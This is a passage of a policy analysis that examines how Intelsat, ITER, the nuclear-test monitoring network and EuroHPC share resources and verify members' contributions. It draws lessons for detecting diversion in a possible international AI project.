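Each state could name a telecommunications body, public or private, to invest on its behalf. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each investor a percentage of the whole system rather than particular satellites. The negotiators based the first percentages on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave Comsat about 60%. All later members together could receive no more than 17%, so Comsat would always keep just over half.

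The definitive *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) took effect in February 1973 and based ownership shares on actual use instead of estimates. Each March, Intelsat compared what its members owed for using the satellites over the previous six months. A member that owed 5% of the total had to own 5% of the system and provide 5% of any new capital.

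In a hypothetical example, a member owed $3 million of the $60 million in total charges and had owned 4% of Intelsat the year before. Intelsat's property was worth $300 million after depreciation and debts. It needed $80 million that year for new satellites and could return $70 million of its revenue to the owners.

| What the rules set | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New investment share | $3 million ÷ $60 million | 5% |
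| Payment for the larger share | (5% − 4%) × $300 million | $3 million |
| Contribution to new satellites | 5% × $80 million | $4 million |
| Money returned to the member as an owner | 5% × $70 million | $3.5 million |

The member would also pay about $6 million a year in charges, like any other user. But heavy users were also large owners, so they got back much of what they paid and had less to gain from hiding their use.

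Votes on the board of governors followed the investment shares, except that most purely domestic traffic did not count toward votes and no governor could cast more than 40% of them. If all the traffic is international and the largest owner on a board of 21 has 52% of the investment, it loses 12 percentage points of the vote. The other 20 governors divide these equally and gain 0.6 points each, so the member in the example has 5.6% of the votes instead of 5%.

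If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. An owner with 40% of the votes could on its own block the first route, but it needed three allies to block the second. Under the earlier interim rules, Comsat could veto anything.

### A manager that knew more than the other owners

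Comsat had ordered Early Bird before the other members joined. As manager, it drafted the budgets, evaluated bids, signed contracts in its own name, collected the members' payments and operated the satellites. It also had most of the votes on the committee that was supposed to supervise it.

The other members had some protection. On fourteen important matters, including budgets and large contracts, Comsat needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. On some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so Comsat could then overrule Europe with their help.

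Members on the committee could ask Comsat for any information they needed for their work, and could inspect its records of the costs it charged to the project. But a member or group of members needed 1.5% of the shares for a seat, and the agreement did not give these rights to smaller members outside a group. Members could also nominate engineers to help assess satellite designs, although Comsat had to approve the committee's choice. The committee voted on every contract above $500,000, but it relied on Comsat's evaluation of the bids.

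European members complained that Comsat could not represent everyone fairly. It managed Intelsat for all the members, but it was also a private company with shareholders to satisfy, and as the American member it had to consider the US government's wishes. They also resented that American companies won most of the early contracts. The interim rules required Comsat to spread contracts among the members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. A European firm that lost had no easy way to find out whether its bid was worse or Comsat had favoured an American one.

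The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had the opposite worry. David Acheson, who had been Comsat's general counsel, recalled in COMSAT History's interview *David C Acheson* that the commission did not know whether European telecommunications authorities were partly behind the company's plans for new satellites. Each side could suspect Comsat of serving the other because Comsat saw more than either did. These suspicions are not evidence that Comsat misused the pool, and MacAskill and Hadshar report that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

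By October 1967 the Americans considered Intelsat a success and wanted to keep its essential concept, but they accepted that changes could improve cooperation (*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, 1967). Negotiations on the definitive agreements began in 1969 and lasted more than two years.

| | Interim rules, from 1964 | Definitive rules, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | About 60% at first, with a veto | At most 40% |
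| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Bookkeeping and payments | Comsat | Intelsat's secretary general, later its director general |
| Who could inspect the accounts | Members of the committee | Any investor |
| Choice between equally good bids | Spread work in proportion to shares | Encourage worldwide competition |
| Use of inventions from joint contracts | Free, but only for Intelsat's satellites and their control equipment | Free for Intelsat's satellites and the earth stations using them; for a fair price elsewhere |

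The change of manager was gradual. At first the secretary general could sit in on Comsat's main contract negotiations and report on its performance, but could not supervise it. The agreement required a director general to take over supervision by the end of 1976. The change in bookkeeping was perhaps just as valuable to the members. The secretary general now kept the accounts and reimbursed Comsat for its authorised spending, so Comsat no longer controlled the main record of where the money had gone.

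### What members could check after 1973

Independent auditors examined the accounts every year, and any member could get copies of Intelsat's documents on request. The secretary general prepared monthly financial statements and arranged inventories of Intelsat's property. Comsat had to distribute reports comparing the actual use of the satellites with forecasts, and give governors any information they needed to do their jobs.

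Members also had physical evidence of who was using the satellites. An earth station could use the system only with Intelsat's approval and on frequencies Intelsat had assigned to it. Comsat's duties included monitoring the frequencies and satellite power that each station used. If a member rented 60 telephone circuits but transmitted on 80, it would interfere with someone else or draw more power than expected. An international circuit also needed a station at each end. The two stations usually had different owners, whose records should have matched. For most of its experiments, CERN's computing grid had no second record as reliable as this.

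On money and capacity, Intelsat supports Harack and colleagues' claim that joint institutions tend to give their members enough information. Monitoring could show how much of a satellite a station used, but not what the calls were for, so it could not distinguish an army's order for spare parts from an airline's. The 1971 agreement prohibited Intelsat from providing separate satellites or specialised services, such as navigation, for military purposes, but it did not limit military use of ordinary telephone calls and leased lines. The Pentagon had wanted to use the civilian network for all but classified messages.

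The negotiators avoided this problem by not banning ordinary military traffic. An AI pool that banned military uses would face it, because metering chip-hours would not reveal those uses.

### Satellites and technology outside the system

Intelsat paid companies to develop satellites and made the results available to its members. The interim rules allowed members to use inventions from this work free of charge, but only in the joint system. They gave Intelsat no right to inspect a member's factories, so its records would not have shown whether a company had used what it learned to build a national satellite. The definitive rules largely removed the restriction by letting members use the inventions elsewhere for a fair price. This made such uses lawful, but the other members could still be unaware of them.

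The United States was more careful with rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. The interim rules for sharing inventions excluded anything related to rockets. In the 1970s, France and West Germany built two experimental satellites called Symphonie and had to ask the United States to launch them. It agreed on condition that nobody used them commercially. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, which became Ariane.

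Members could also build separate satellite systems. Before setting up a civilian international system, they had to give Intelsat the relevant information and consult it about interference and economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. The agreement did not apply to satellites used solely for national security, so members did not have to report the number or capabilities of these satellites. The United States had been launching military communications satellites since 1966, and Britain followed in 1969.

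As at CERN, keeping military work out of the agreement probably made it easier for governments to join. It also meant that members could have known everything about Intelsat and still learned nothing about the leading state's most sensitive satellites. An AI agreement with the same exemption would let a member help build a civilian model while training a military one at home, perhaps with know-how from the joint project.

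### How good a precedent Intelsat is for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do essentially all economically relevant intellectual work as well as the most capable people. Other writers usually look to CERN or the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites, rather than for science or war. They consider Intelsat a valuable and neglected addition to the other two models, but don't claim that it is clearly better. A 2026 proposal develops an "Intelsat for AGI" in more detail.

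They make a good case that Intelsat shows how to start a joint project. From the beginning, Intelsat had rules for dividing the income from a product its members wanted to sell, which CERN never needed. The United States kept control through weighted votes, but its allies got real influence and access to technology. The governments signed an agreement only two years after Congress created Comsat, because they started with a small group and postponed their hardest disagreements.

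Intelsat is much weaker evidence that members of an AI project could prevent diversion. MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four differences between satellites and AGI: the size of the benefits, the military stakes, the role of governments, and American dependence on allies. They leave enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology to future work. The most important difference for diversion, which is not among their four, is that nobody could copy Intelsat's satellites.

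A member that wanted more than its share had to transmit through a satellite that Intelsat was monitoring, and it lost access if the other members expelled it. Even with a full set of drawings, it would have needed years and a great deal of money to build its own satellite, and then a rocket to launch it. By contrast, someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, usually far fewer than it took to train.

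Compensating an expelled member would also be harder for an AI institution than it was for Intelsat. The 1971 agreement entitled a departing member to the book value of its share, less what it still owed, paid in instalments. That was fair compensation for a share in a telephone system, but a state that had relied on a joint AI model for its defence would be unlikely to accept money in place of access.

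An AI project could imitate Intelsat by letting members use the model only over a network, metering their use and cutting off any member that cheats. But the staff running the model would still have access to the weights, and Intelsat's operator in its early years was Comsat, a company from the most powerful member, the United States. Comsat could at worst have favoured American suppliers or American traffic, whereas a company in the same position at an AI project could take the model itself.

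To deal with the military risks, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving only a small group of founders full access to the technology, and everyone else limited access. They also consider restricting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Fewer people could then copy the model, but members with limited access would be in much the same position as Comsat's partners in 1964. MacAskill and Hadshar hope AI might help check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes. That might work inside the project's data centres, but it could not detect what someone did with a stolen copy elsewhere.

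MacAskill and Hadshar's case for interim agreements also depends on how the balance of power changes. European governments accepted American control in 1964 partly because they expected their own industries to catch up before the renegotiation, and they did gain ground. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might refuse such a deal if it expected its lead in AI to grow. Its allies would have even more reason to worry, because a leading model that speeds up research could leave them far behind before the talks reopened. Their best protection is probably the chip industry, since the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But that protection would last only until the United States could make the chips itself or had enough of them.

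## ITER and the nuclear-test monitoring network

Intelsat began among American allies, but the United States, Russia and China all take part in two other large technical institutions. One is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that they and four other members are building from parts they each contribute. The other is a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, to which members contribute measurements taken mostly on their own territory.

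### How ITER's members add up their contributions

ITER is designed to take in 50 megawatts of heat and release 500 megawatts of power by fusing hydrogen atoms. Its members signed the founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), in Paris in November 2006. The European Union, as host, covers about 45.5% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover 9.1% each.

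Members provide about 90% of this as components and buildings instead of cash, according to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*. Each wanted its own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they divided the machine among themselves. For example, factories in six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets. Each member's "domestic agency" places the contracts at home.

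The members gave every component a value in a special currency, the ITER Unit of Account, so that they could compare contributions as different as a Russian magnet and Korean steelwork. A thousand units, or 1 kIUA, equalled $1 million at 1989 prices. A member receives credit for the agreed value whatever the part costs, so inflation and exchange rates do not change the members' shares, and the supplier pays for any overrun.

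*Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, a contract drafted by Minihane (2012), shows how this works. The United States promised two instruments for measuring the hot gas in the reactor, and the structure to hold them. The package was worth 4.455 kIUA, about 0.15% of all contributions in kind. The American agency could claim credit as it reached milestones before final delivery, but it had to send evidence with each claim. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, then had 45 days to approve the claim or explain its refusal. If it didn't answer, the claim counted as approved.

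Inspectors would examine the equipment on arrival, and engineers would test it again before and after installation. The ITER Organization would own the equipment once it had arrived and passed a preliminary acceptance check. The Americans would still have to repair hidden manufacturing faults for two years or until the reactor first ran, whichever came first. If they couldn't deliver at all, the ITER Organization could cancel the contract, buy the equipment itself and charge them for it.

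This is better evidence than members of CERN's computing grid get, because the recipient tests what the contributor has sent. But members learn little from it about what the machine costs. In 2007 the US Department of Energy put the American share at a preliminary $1.1 billion. By August 2013 its project office expected $3.9 billion, and reviewers inside the department thought $4 billion to $6.5 billion more likely, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Fusion Energy* (2014). None of this changed the credit that the United States would receive, so the accounts in ITER's own currency could balance even though the expected American cost had more than tripled.

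### Audits, inventions and peaceful use

A council of all seven members governs ITER. It meets twice a year, adopts the budget and approves an annual update of the project plan. The ITER agreement also provides for two independent checks on the managers.

A Financial Audit Board, with one person from each member, examines the ITER Organization's accounts every year. It must establish whether income and spending were lawful and matched the budget, and whether the managers handled the money soundly. American, Russian and Chinese auditors therefore work on the same books, which should reassure rivals more than an audit by one member's national office. However, most of the money for components never passes through these accounts, because the domestic agencies spend it at home.

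Every two years, the council must also appoint an outsider to assess the management. This assessor has access to any staff, books or records he or she considers relevant, and reports only to the council. American officials told GAO that they had pushed hard for this rule during the negotiations.

ITER's members must share what they invent for the project, though they don't share everything they know. A member that develops something new for ITER keeps the patent, but it must tell the other members, let them use the invention free in publicly funded fusion research, and offer them a licence for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as any other customer gets. The licences remain valid if a member leaves.

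Older trade secrets get more protection than new inventions. If a Japanese manufacturer uses a confidential process to make a magnet, the ITER Organization may use the details to run and repair the machine, but the other members can expect only Japan's "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part. These rules give members little reason to steal new inventions, but they keep some of the most valuable know-how out of the pool.

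Under Article 20 of the ITER Agreement, members may use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass any of it to outsiders for weapons or other military uses. This matters because ITER will burn tritium, a form of hydrogen that nuclear powers also use to make their warheads more powerful, and a warhead needs only a few grams. But the article does not provide for inspectors. Members must act transparently and consult one another, and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent.

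The article also exempts anything a member has developed independently. If a company that made magnets for ITER later built better ones for a navy, the other members would have to determine whether it had learned how through its ITER work. Nobody has seriously tested the clause, perhaps because the members with the most use for tritium in weapons already have their own supplies.

The ITER agreement also has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia stayed in ITER after it invaded Ukraine, and in November 2022 it shipped a 200-tonne ring magnet from St Petersburg while CERN was preparing to end its cooperation with Russia. Contributions in kind make a partner hard to replace. Without Russia, the other members would have had to find another factory able to make the magnet.

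### The schedule that staff could not challenge

In 2010 the ITER Council approved an official schedule for the whole project. In 2013 it received its third management assessment, from a team of three Americans led by William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories (Fusion Power Associates, *ITER Council Focuses on Management*, 2014).

Madia's team found that the schedule was unreliable, partly because of the managers. Staff had worked out dates they considered more realistic, but senior managers insisted on keeping the official ones and did not let staff challenge them openly. The council had also failed to act on many recommendations from a 2009 assessment. GAO reported that the team attributed this to the council's habit of deciding by consensus, which led it to avoid or delay difficult decisions.

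In *Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti* (2014), Robert Iotti, who became chair of the council in January 2014, told a committee of the US Congress that until recently the project had met only about half its milestones. When the project missed a milestone, its managers simply set a new date. A member could therefore read a detailed plan at every meeting without learning when the reactor would be finished.

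The council announced in February 2014 that it would adopt reforms in response to all the recommendations, but it allowed only council members and a few senior managers to see the assessment. Iotti told *Science* (2014) that the council feared outsiders would take the findings as a sign of major failure. The *New Yorker* soon obtained the summary, which warned that the project "could drift out of control" (*Physics Today*, *Turmoil at ITER continues*, 2014). Claessens wrote in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (2020) that the full assessment had still not been officially published.

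The members already knew that the official completion date was wrong, but they had no reliable one to replace it. By early 2014 the expected date had moved from 2016 to 2018 and then to 2020, and Science reported that few people believed even the 2020 date. The US Department of Energy had sent other members papers criticising the schedule, but it never put a formal proposal to the council. Eight of the ten experts GAO interviewed said the department was not getting enough information from the ITER Organization and the other members to plan its own work.

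The project's structure made this hard to correct. The director-general was responsible for the whole machine but had no direct control over the domestic agencies, which held nearly all the money. If he wanted to change a component and the agency supplying it couldn't afford the change, the decision stalled. Iotti told Congress that a single member could block a decision on cost or schedule by withholding its agreement. Any member might also cause the next delay, which probably discouraged members from pressing one another for frank answers.

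Outside reviewers were also fallible. In April 2016 an independent panel appointed by the council judged that ITER could reasonably start in 2025, though it rejected the request for another €4.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *Report supports ITER's delayed schedule but not its ballooning budget* (2016). The council based its new plan on that date, which the project also missed.

The accounts gave members little warning. The ITER Organization's *2019 ITER Financial Report* recorded the auditors' view that the accounts were true and fair, and mentioned "increasing challenges" in keeping to the 2025 date. By October 2020 the managers had admitted that they couldn't meet it. In June 2021, the *2020 ITER Financial Report* called the accounts a "fully transparent description" of the organisation's finances. That description may well have been correct, but an auditor can confirm that a project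 bought what its budget allowed without knowing whether the parts will fit together.

### The 2024 plan and progress by 2026

ITER's managers presented a new schedule in June 2024, more than three and a half years after they had given up on the old one. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the two schedules.

| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief test at low energy | 2034, research with a more complete machine |
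| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large amounts of fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

The four-year delay in the last row is a fairer measure of the slippage than the nine-year delay in the first row, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value. The managers blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, faulty parts and their own optimism. In the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, the chair of the council mentioned defects in sections of the vacuum vessel and in cooling pipes.

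Although the accounting system had made members' shares easy to compare, it made the total cost hard to state, and members still had no public figure for it. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, estimated that the delay would add €5 billion but declined to give an overall figure because of the "complexity" of funding through contributions in kind, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

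The project has gone better since then. OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reports that the last of the vacuum vessel's nine sections arrived from Italy on 2 October 2026, so all the parts of the reactor's core are now on site. Workers had lowered the sixth section into the pit on 28 July, nearly six months ahead of schedule. They expect to install the last in mid-2027 instead of December 2027, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The dates of 2034, 2036 and 2039 have not changed. Members can now judge progress by counting the 1,100-tonne assemblies in the pit, where delays are much harder to hide than changes to a milestone on paper.

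### Why poor performance can hide diversion

Nothing suggests that anyone diverted ITER's resources. The money went on fusion, but it bought less than the members expected, and later. Auditors look mainly for resources used for other purposes, rather than for managers who hide delays by misreporting what the project has achieved, so a project can have clean accounts and still be failing.

Poor performance also makes diversion harder to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of suppliers secretly use a project's equipment for other work and therefore miss 90% of their milestones. If honest suppliers miss 50% of theirs, as ITER did until 2014, a missed milestone raises the probability that a supplier is diverting equipment from 1% to only 1.8%. If honest suppliers missed only 5%, the probability would rise to about 15%. Members who want to catch cheats therefore have a reason to insist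 on realistic schedules, even if they can tolerate delay.

AI projects would be particularly vulnerable to this problem because training runs can fail and produce nothing useful. A manager could claim that chip-hours spent on secret work had gone to a failed experiment.

### How the test-ban network shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, has nevertheless built most of the monitoring network that the treaty calls for.

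The full nuclear-test monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and about half are also meant to detect radioactive gases such as xenon. The host states own and operate the stations, but the stations have to meet common technical standards.

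When a sensor records a signal, equipment at the station adds a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the data. Satellite and land links carry the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The main seismic, underwater and infrasound stations transmit continuously, while an air-filter sample takes about three days to collect, cool and measure. Computers in Vienna combine signals from different stations to estimate where and when something happened, and issue a first list of events within about two hours. Analysts then correct the computers' mistakes and publish a reviewed bulletin.

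Any state that has signed the treaty can receive both the bulletins and the raw data. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can have its own seismologists analyze the raw data, and one with no seismologists can use the bulletins. CERN's members also rely on published results, but they usually wait months for the experiment teams to release them.

The analysts may filter out events that look like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves it to the states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Seismic waves can show that something exploded without showing that the explosion was nuclear, so radioactive gas may provide the decisive evidence. After North Korea's test in February 2013, it took 55 days for a station in Takasaki, Japan, to detect telltale radioactive xenon.

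If the treaty came into force, a member could also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the executive council would have to approve. Until then, each government draws its own conclusions from the data. The CTBTO therefore does not have to accuse the states that host its stations, but members can agree on the data and still disagree about what happened.

### The silence after Nyonoksa

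On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people, including five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American officials later said the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

Four of the network's stations, three seismic and one infrasound, detected an event that matched the explosion. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data. Those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The operators of the Dubna and Kirov stations blamed communication and network problems. Lassina Zerbo, who led the CTBTO, publicly confirmed the gaps, and on 20 August he announced that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending the missing data.

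All the members could see that the stations had stopped sending data, and the timing looked suspicious. Russia hosts eight radionuclide stations. If each had a 5% chance of being out of action at any given time, and they failed independently, at least four would be down together in only about one check in 2,700. But stations that share a communications system don't fail independently, and the operators blamed a network fault. The outage was good grounds for asking questions but did not prove that anyone had switched the stations off.

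The CTBTO could ask for the data but could not compel Russia to send it. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that transmission was voluntary and that the accident did not concern the organisation. His argument had a legal basis, because the treaty was not in force and covers nuclear explosions, not accidents with nuclear engines. Even if the treaty had been in force, members could have done little more than suspend Russia's rights or take the matter to the United Nations, and they could not have restarted a station from Vienna.

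Russia also had an understandable motive for withholding the data. The mixture of radioactive particles in the air can reveal what kind of reactor released them, so filters installed to detect bomb tests might have exposed details of a secret missile. Some details emerged anyway when Russia's weather service reported on 26 August that it had found short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in Severodvinsk, which foreign experts took as evidence of a reactor.

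Gaps in the data can also create suspicion that may be unfounded. In 2020 the US State Department cited interruptions in data from Chinese stations among its reasons for concern about China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The CTBTO replied that the stations had transmitted continuously since the end of August 2019. An earlier gap had coincided with negotiations over how China would operate the stations, which may explain it.

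### What rivals could learn from each design

ITER's managers could hide the true state of the project for years because they produced most of the information about it. The test-ban network is harder to mislead because its members receive the measurements themselves, and no single government runs all the instruments. A host that cuts off data from its own stations has no control over those in neighbouring countries, and digital signatures make the data much harder to forge than to withhold.

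ITER could adopt part of this design by sending every member the dates and test results from the factories as they come in, so that delegates wouldn't have to wait for the managers' summary. But this would be harder to organise than sharing seismograms. Members could judge how much a late weld in Italy matters only if they also knew which other parts depend on it, and companies would object to revealing their production problems to competitors.

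The network also has the advantage that other countries can detect a large explosion from outside, because it sends waves through the ground whether or not the host cooperates. Computing sends out no such signal, so members of a joint AI project among rivals would depend on instruments inside the data centre, and the host could disconnect all of them at once.

Sharing all data with everyone also works only while the data are harmless. Earthquake recordings reveal no secrets, so Russia and China usually have no reason to withhold them. Detailed logs from a secret AI project would be more like the air-filter readings after Nyonoksa, so a host could disconnect the instruments and claim, perhaps truthfully, that it was protecting the project's secrets.

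## AI resources that states already pool

The best-developed pool of computing for AI belongs to close partners, unlike ITER and the test-ban network, which have rivals among their members. The partners share it through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and individual states. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), its members include the Union, the 27 EU states, Iceland and Norway. Four more countries can belong if they join the relevant EU funding programmes.

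CERN's grid links computers that belong to separate owners, whereas EuroHPC owns or co-owns most of the machines it shares out. EuroHPC's members therefore have a stronger claim to know what happens on those machines.

### Who pays for a machine and who gets its time

A state that wants to host a supercomputer offers a site and promises, alone or with other states, to cover whatever the Union doesn't pay. The Union gets computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, and the states that paid the rest divide the remaining time. The Union's maximum share depends on the type of machine.

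| Type | Most the Union pays | Who pays the rest | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | The host state or a group of states | EuroHPC |
| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | The host state or a group of states | EuroHPC and the paying states |
| Industrial supercomputer | 35% of purchase costs | A group of companies | EuroHPC, alone or with the companies |
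| AI gigafactory (since 2026) | 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment | States at least match the Union; companies pay the rest and all running costs | EuroHPC owns the Union's part, or buys computing time instead |

JUPITER, a high-end supercomputer, opened in 2025 at a research centre in Jülich, western Germany. Its budget was about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which would supply 210 million chip-hours a year if they never stopped for maintenance. The European Union and Germany each get half of the machine's time, or up to 105 million chip-hours a year.

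Companies can buy up to 20% of the Union's time (21 million chip-hours on JUPITER) at market prices for commercial work. Time is free for public bodies, for companies working on EU-funded research, and in suitable cases for small companies developing their own products. The 20% cap doesn't apply to Germany's half, for which the 2021 rules require only that the machine as a whole mainly serve publicly funded research, public services and small companies.

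The Union holds half the votes on the governing board. For decisions about buying or disposing of a particular machine, the states divide the other half according to what they paid for it, and a proposal needs 75% of all votes. Germany is the only state that paid for JUPITER, so Germany and the Union can each veto such decisions about it, and the other states have no vote. For decisions about access to the Union's computing time, all the states have equal votes, and a proposal needs the support of the Union and at least half the states. Malta therefore has the same vote as Germany on who may use the Union's half of JUPITER.

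### Which uses the rules allow

Researchers apply for the Union's computing time through calls that stay open all year, and other experts judge the applications. The board can set different rules for projects the Union considers strategic, so a large project can receive time without winning a scientific competition.

The 2021 regulation also said that use of the machines should "focus on civilian applications". The phrase did not ban military work, and the Union could already demand direct access in cases it considered essential to its security and defence. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) dropped the phrase and added "security-use needs" to the purposes that EuroHPC's technologies should serve.

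The change affects what would count as diversion. A member that joined in 2021 could have objected to a large military project because the rules put civilian work first. That objection would now be weaker, although nobody has done anything secretly. Members of a more sensitive AI pool would probably want any such change to require each member's consent.

### What members can check

EuroHPC's members can see fairly well who gets the computing time. Each supercomputer's host must have a certified procedure for auditing the machine's running costs and its users' access times. By 31 January each year, the host sends the governing board an audit report and data on the previous year's use. The executive director's annual report must show how much time each state actually used, and the board monitors how the Union's share is divided among countries and types of user. EuroHPC publishes lists of the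 projects that win time.

None of these records show what a program computed. The director has to monitor whether users comply with their access rights, but no article of the 2021 regulation requires anyone to compare a running job with the user's approved application for computing time. The host also has to protect trade secrets and other confidential data, which limits how closely it can inspect jobs, a mild form of the tradeoff between transparency and security.

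The checks on a project's purpose therefore come mainly before and after it runs. Beforehand, reviewers can ask whether the requested hours make sense for the proposed research. Afterwards, the Union's open science rules require most users to share what they learned, so colleagues may notice if a large project produces nothing. Small companies working on their own products don't have to publish, even when the Union gives them the time for free, so other members have the least evidence of how these companies used it.

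Outsiders have diverted computing time from European research centres. In May 2020 intruders with stolen login details got into machines in several countries, and centres including Jülich took systems offline. Security staff at EGI, a federation of research computing centres, found that one group was using the processors to mine cryptocurrency. In at least one place the group mined only at night, to avoid notice. Anyone checking only the accounting records could have attributed the work to the researchers whose logins the intruders had stolen.

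Someone training an AI model in secret might need only a small part of a machine like JUPITER. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Suppose that 1% of the Union's yearly time on JUPITER, or 1.05 million chip-hours, goes to a mislabelled job. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, the job can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens. Such a model would be far behind the leaders of 2026, but a company or ministry could still find it useful. Members who want to rule this out would need to account for the purpose of more than 99% of the hours.

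### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors audits EuroHPC every year, along with similar research partnerships. Its latest report, for 2025, covers twelve bodies that together pay out about €4 billion a year. Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor* reports that the auditors found all twelve sets of accounts reliable, and the payments lawful at every body except a partnership for global health. On average, the bodies had spent only 73% of their payment budgets, partly because decisions took so long. Grant recipients were still making mistakes such as using the wrong rates for staff costs or claiming ineligible expenses.

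The auditors' more serious complaint is that companies contribute much less than planned. This was still true of several partnerships in 2025, according to Capital. A year earlier, the auditors had singled out EuroHPC as facing "huge difficulties" in meeting its target (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources* reports that under the previous EU research programme, EuroHPC's private members promised €420 million in equipment, staff and other contributions in kind, but delivered €18.4 million, or about 4%. Their target for 2021 to 2027 is at least €900 million.

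This is good evidence that members can verify deliveries. Every contributor has to report the value of what it provided each year, and independent auditors certify the costs, so everyone can see that the companies are behind. But EuroHPC is better at detecting shortfalls than correcting them, as the High Authority for coal and steel often was. The Commission can cut the Union's own payments if other members don't contribute, but that would punish the scientists who need the machines as well as the companies that broke their promises.

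Financial auditors would also struggle to catch a mislabelled job. They can examine whether EuroHPC paid the right price for a machine and whether the host recorded its hours. The EU's anti-fraud office can make on-the-spot checks, but only if it has reason to suspect someone of defrauding the Union, which might include lying to obtain free computing time.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In 2024 the Council gave EuroHPC the new task of setting up "AI factories". An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI, or part of one, with a data centre and staff who help researchers and companies use it. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 in 16 countries, including one at Jülich built around JUPITER. The most advanced would have up to 25,000 AI processors.

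The 2026 regulation describes these sites as suitable mainly for mid-sized models. Its drafters expected frontier AI to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best AI factories have, so they created a larger category, the AI gigafactory. The European Parliament had wanted to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors (European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025)). The final text sets no number and requires only enough capacity to develop and run very large models.

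EuroHPC's new powers took effect on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). The Council also raised the Union's maximum contribution to all of EuroHPC's work from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, not counting additional funds it may receive. In a first round in 2025, companies and governments sent the Commission 76 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, and talked of buying at least 3 million processors in total. The regulation doesn't name any sites or companies, and the governing board will choose them after a formal competition.

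An AI gigafactory is mostly a private project. The Union can pay at most 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, and if it pays that much, the states must contribute at least 17% too. If the equipment costs €3 billion and both pay 17%, together they contribute €1.02 billion, leaving €1.98 billion to private investors.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of computing time | Reporting that the regulation requires |
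|---|---|---|---|
| The Union | €510 million | 17% | A yearly audit report to the governing board |
| Participating states | €510 million | 17% | Whatever each state agrees with EuroHPC |
| The companies | €1.98 billion, plus running costs | 66% | None specified |

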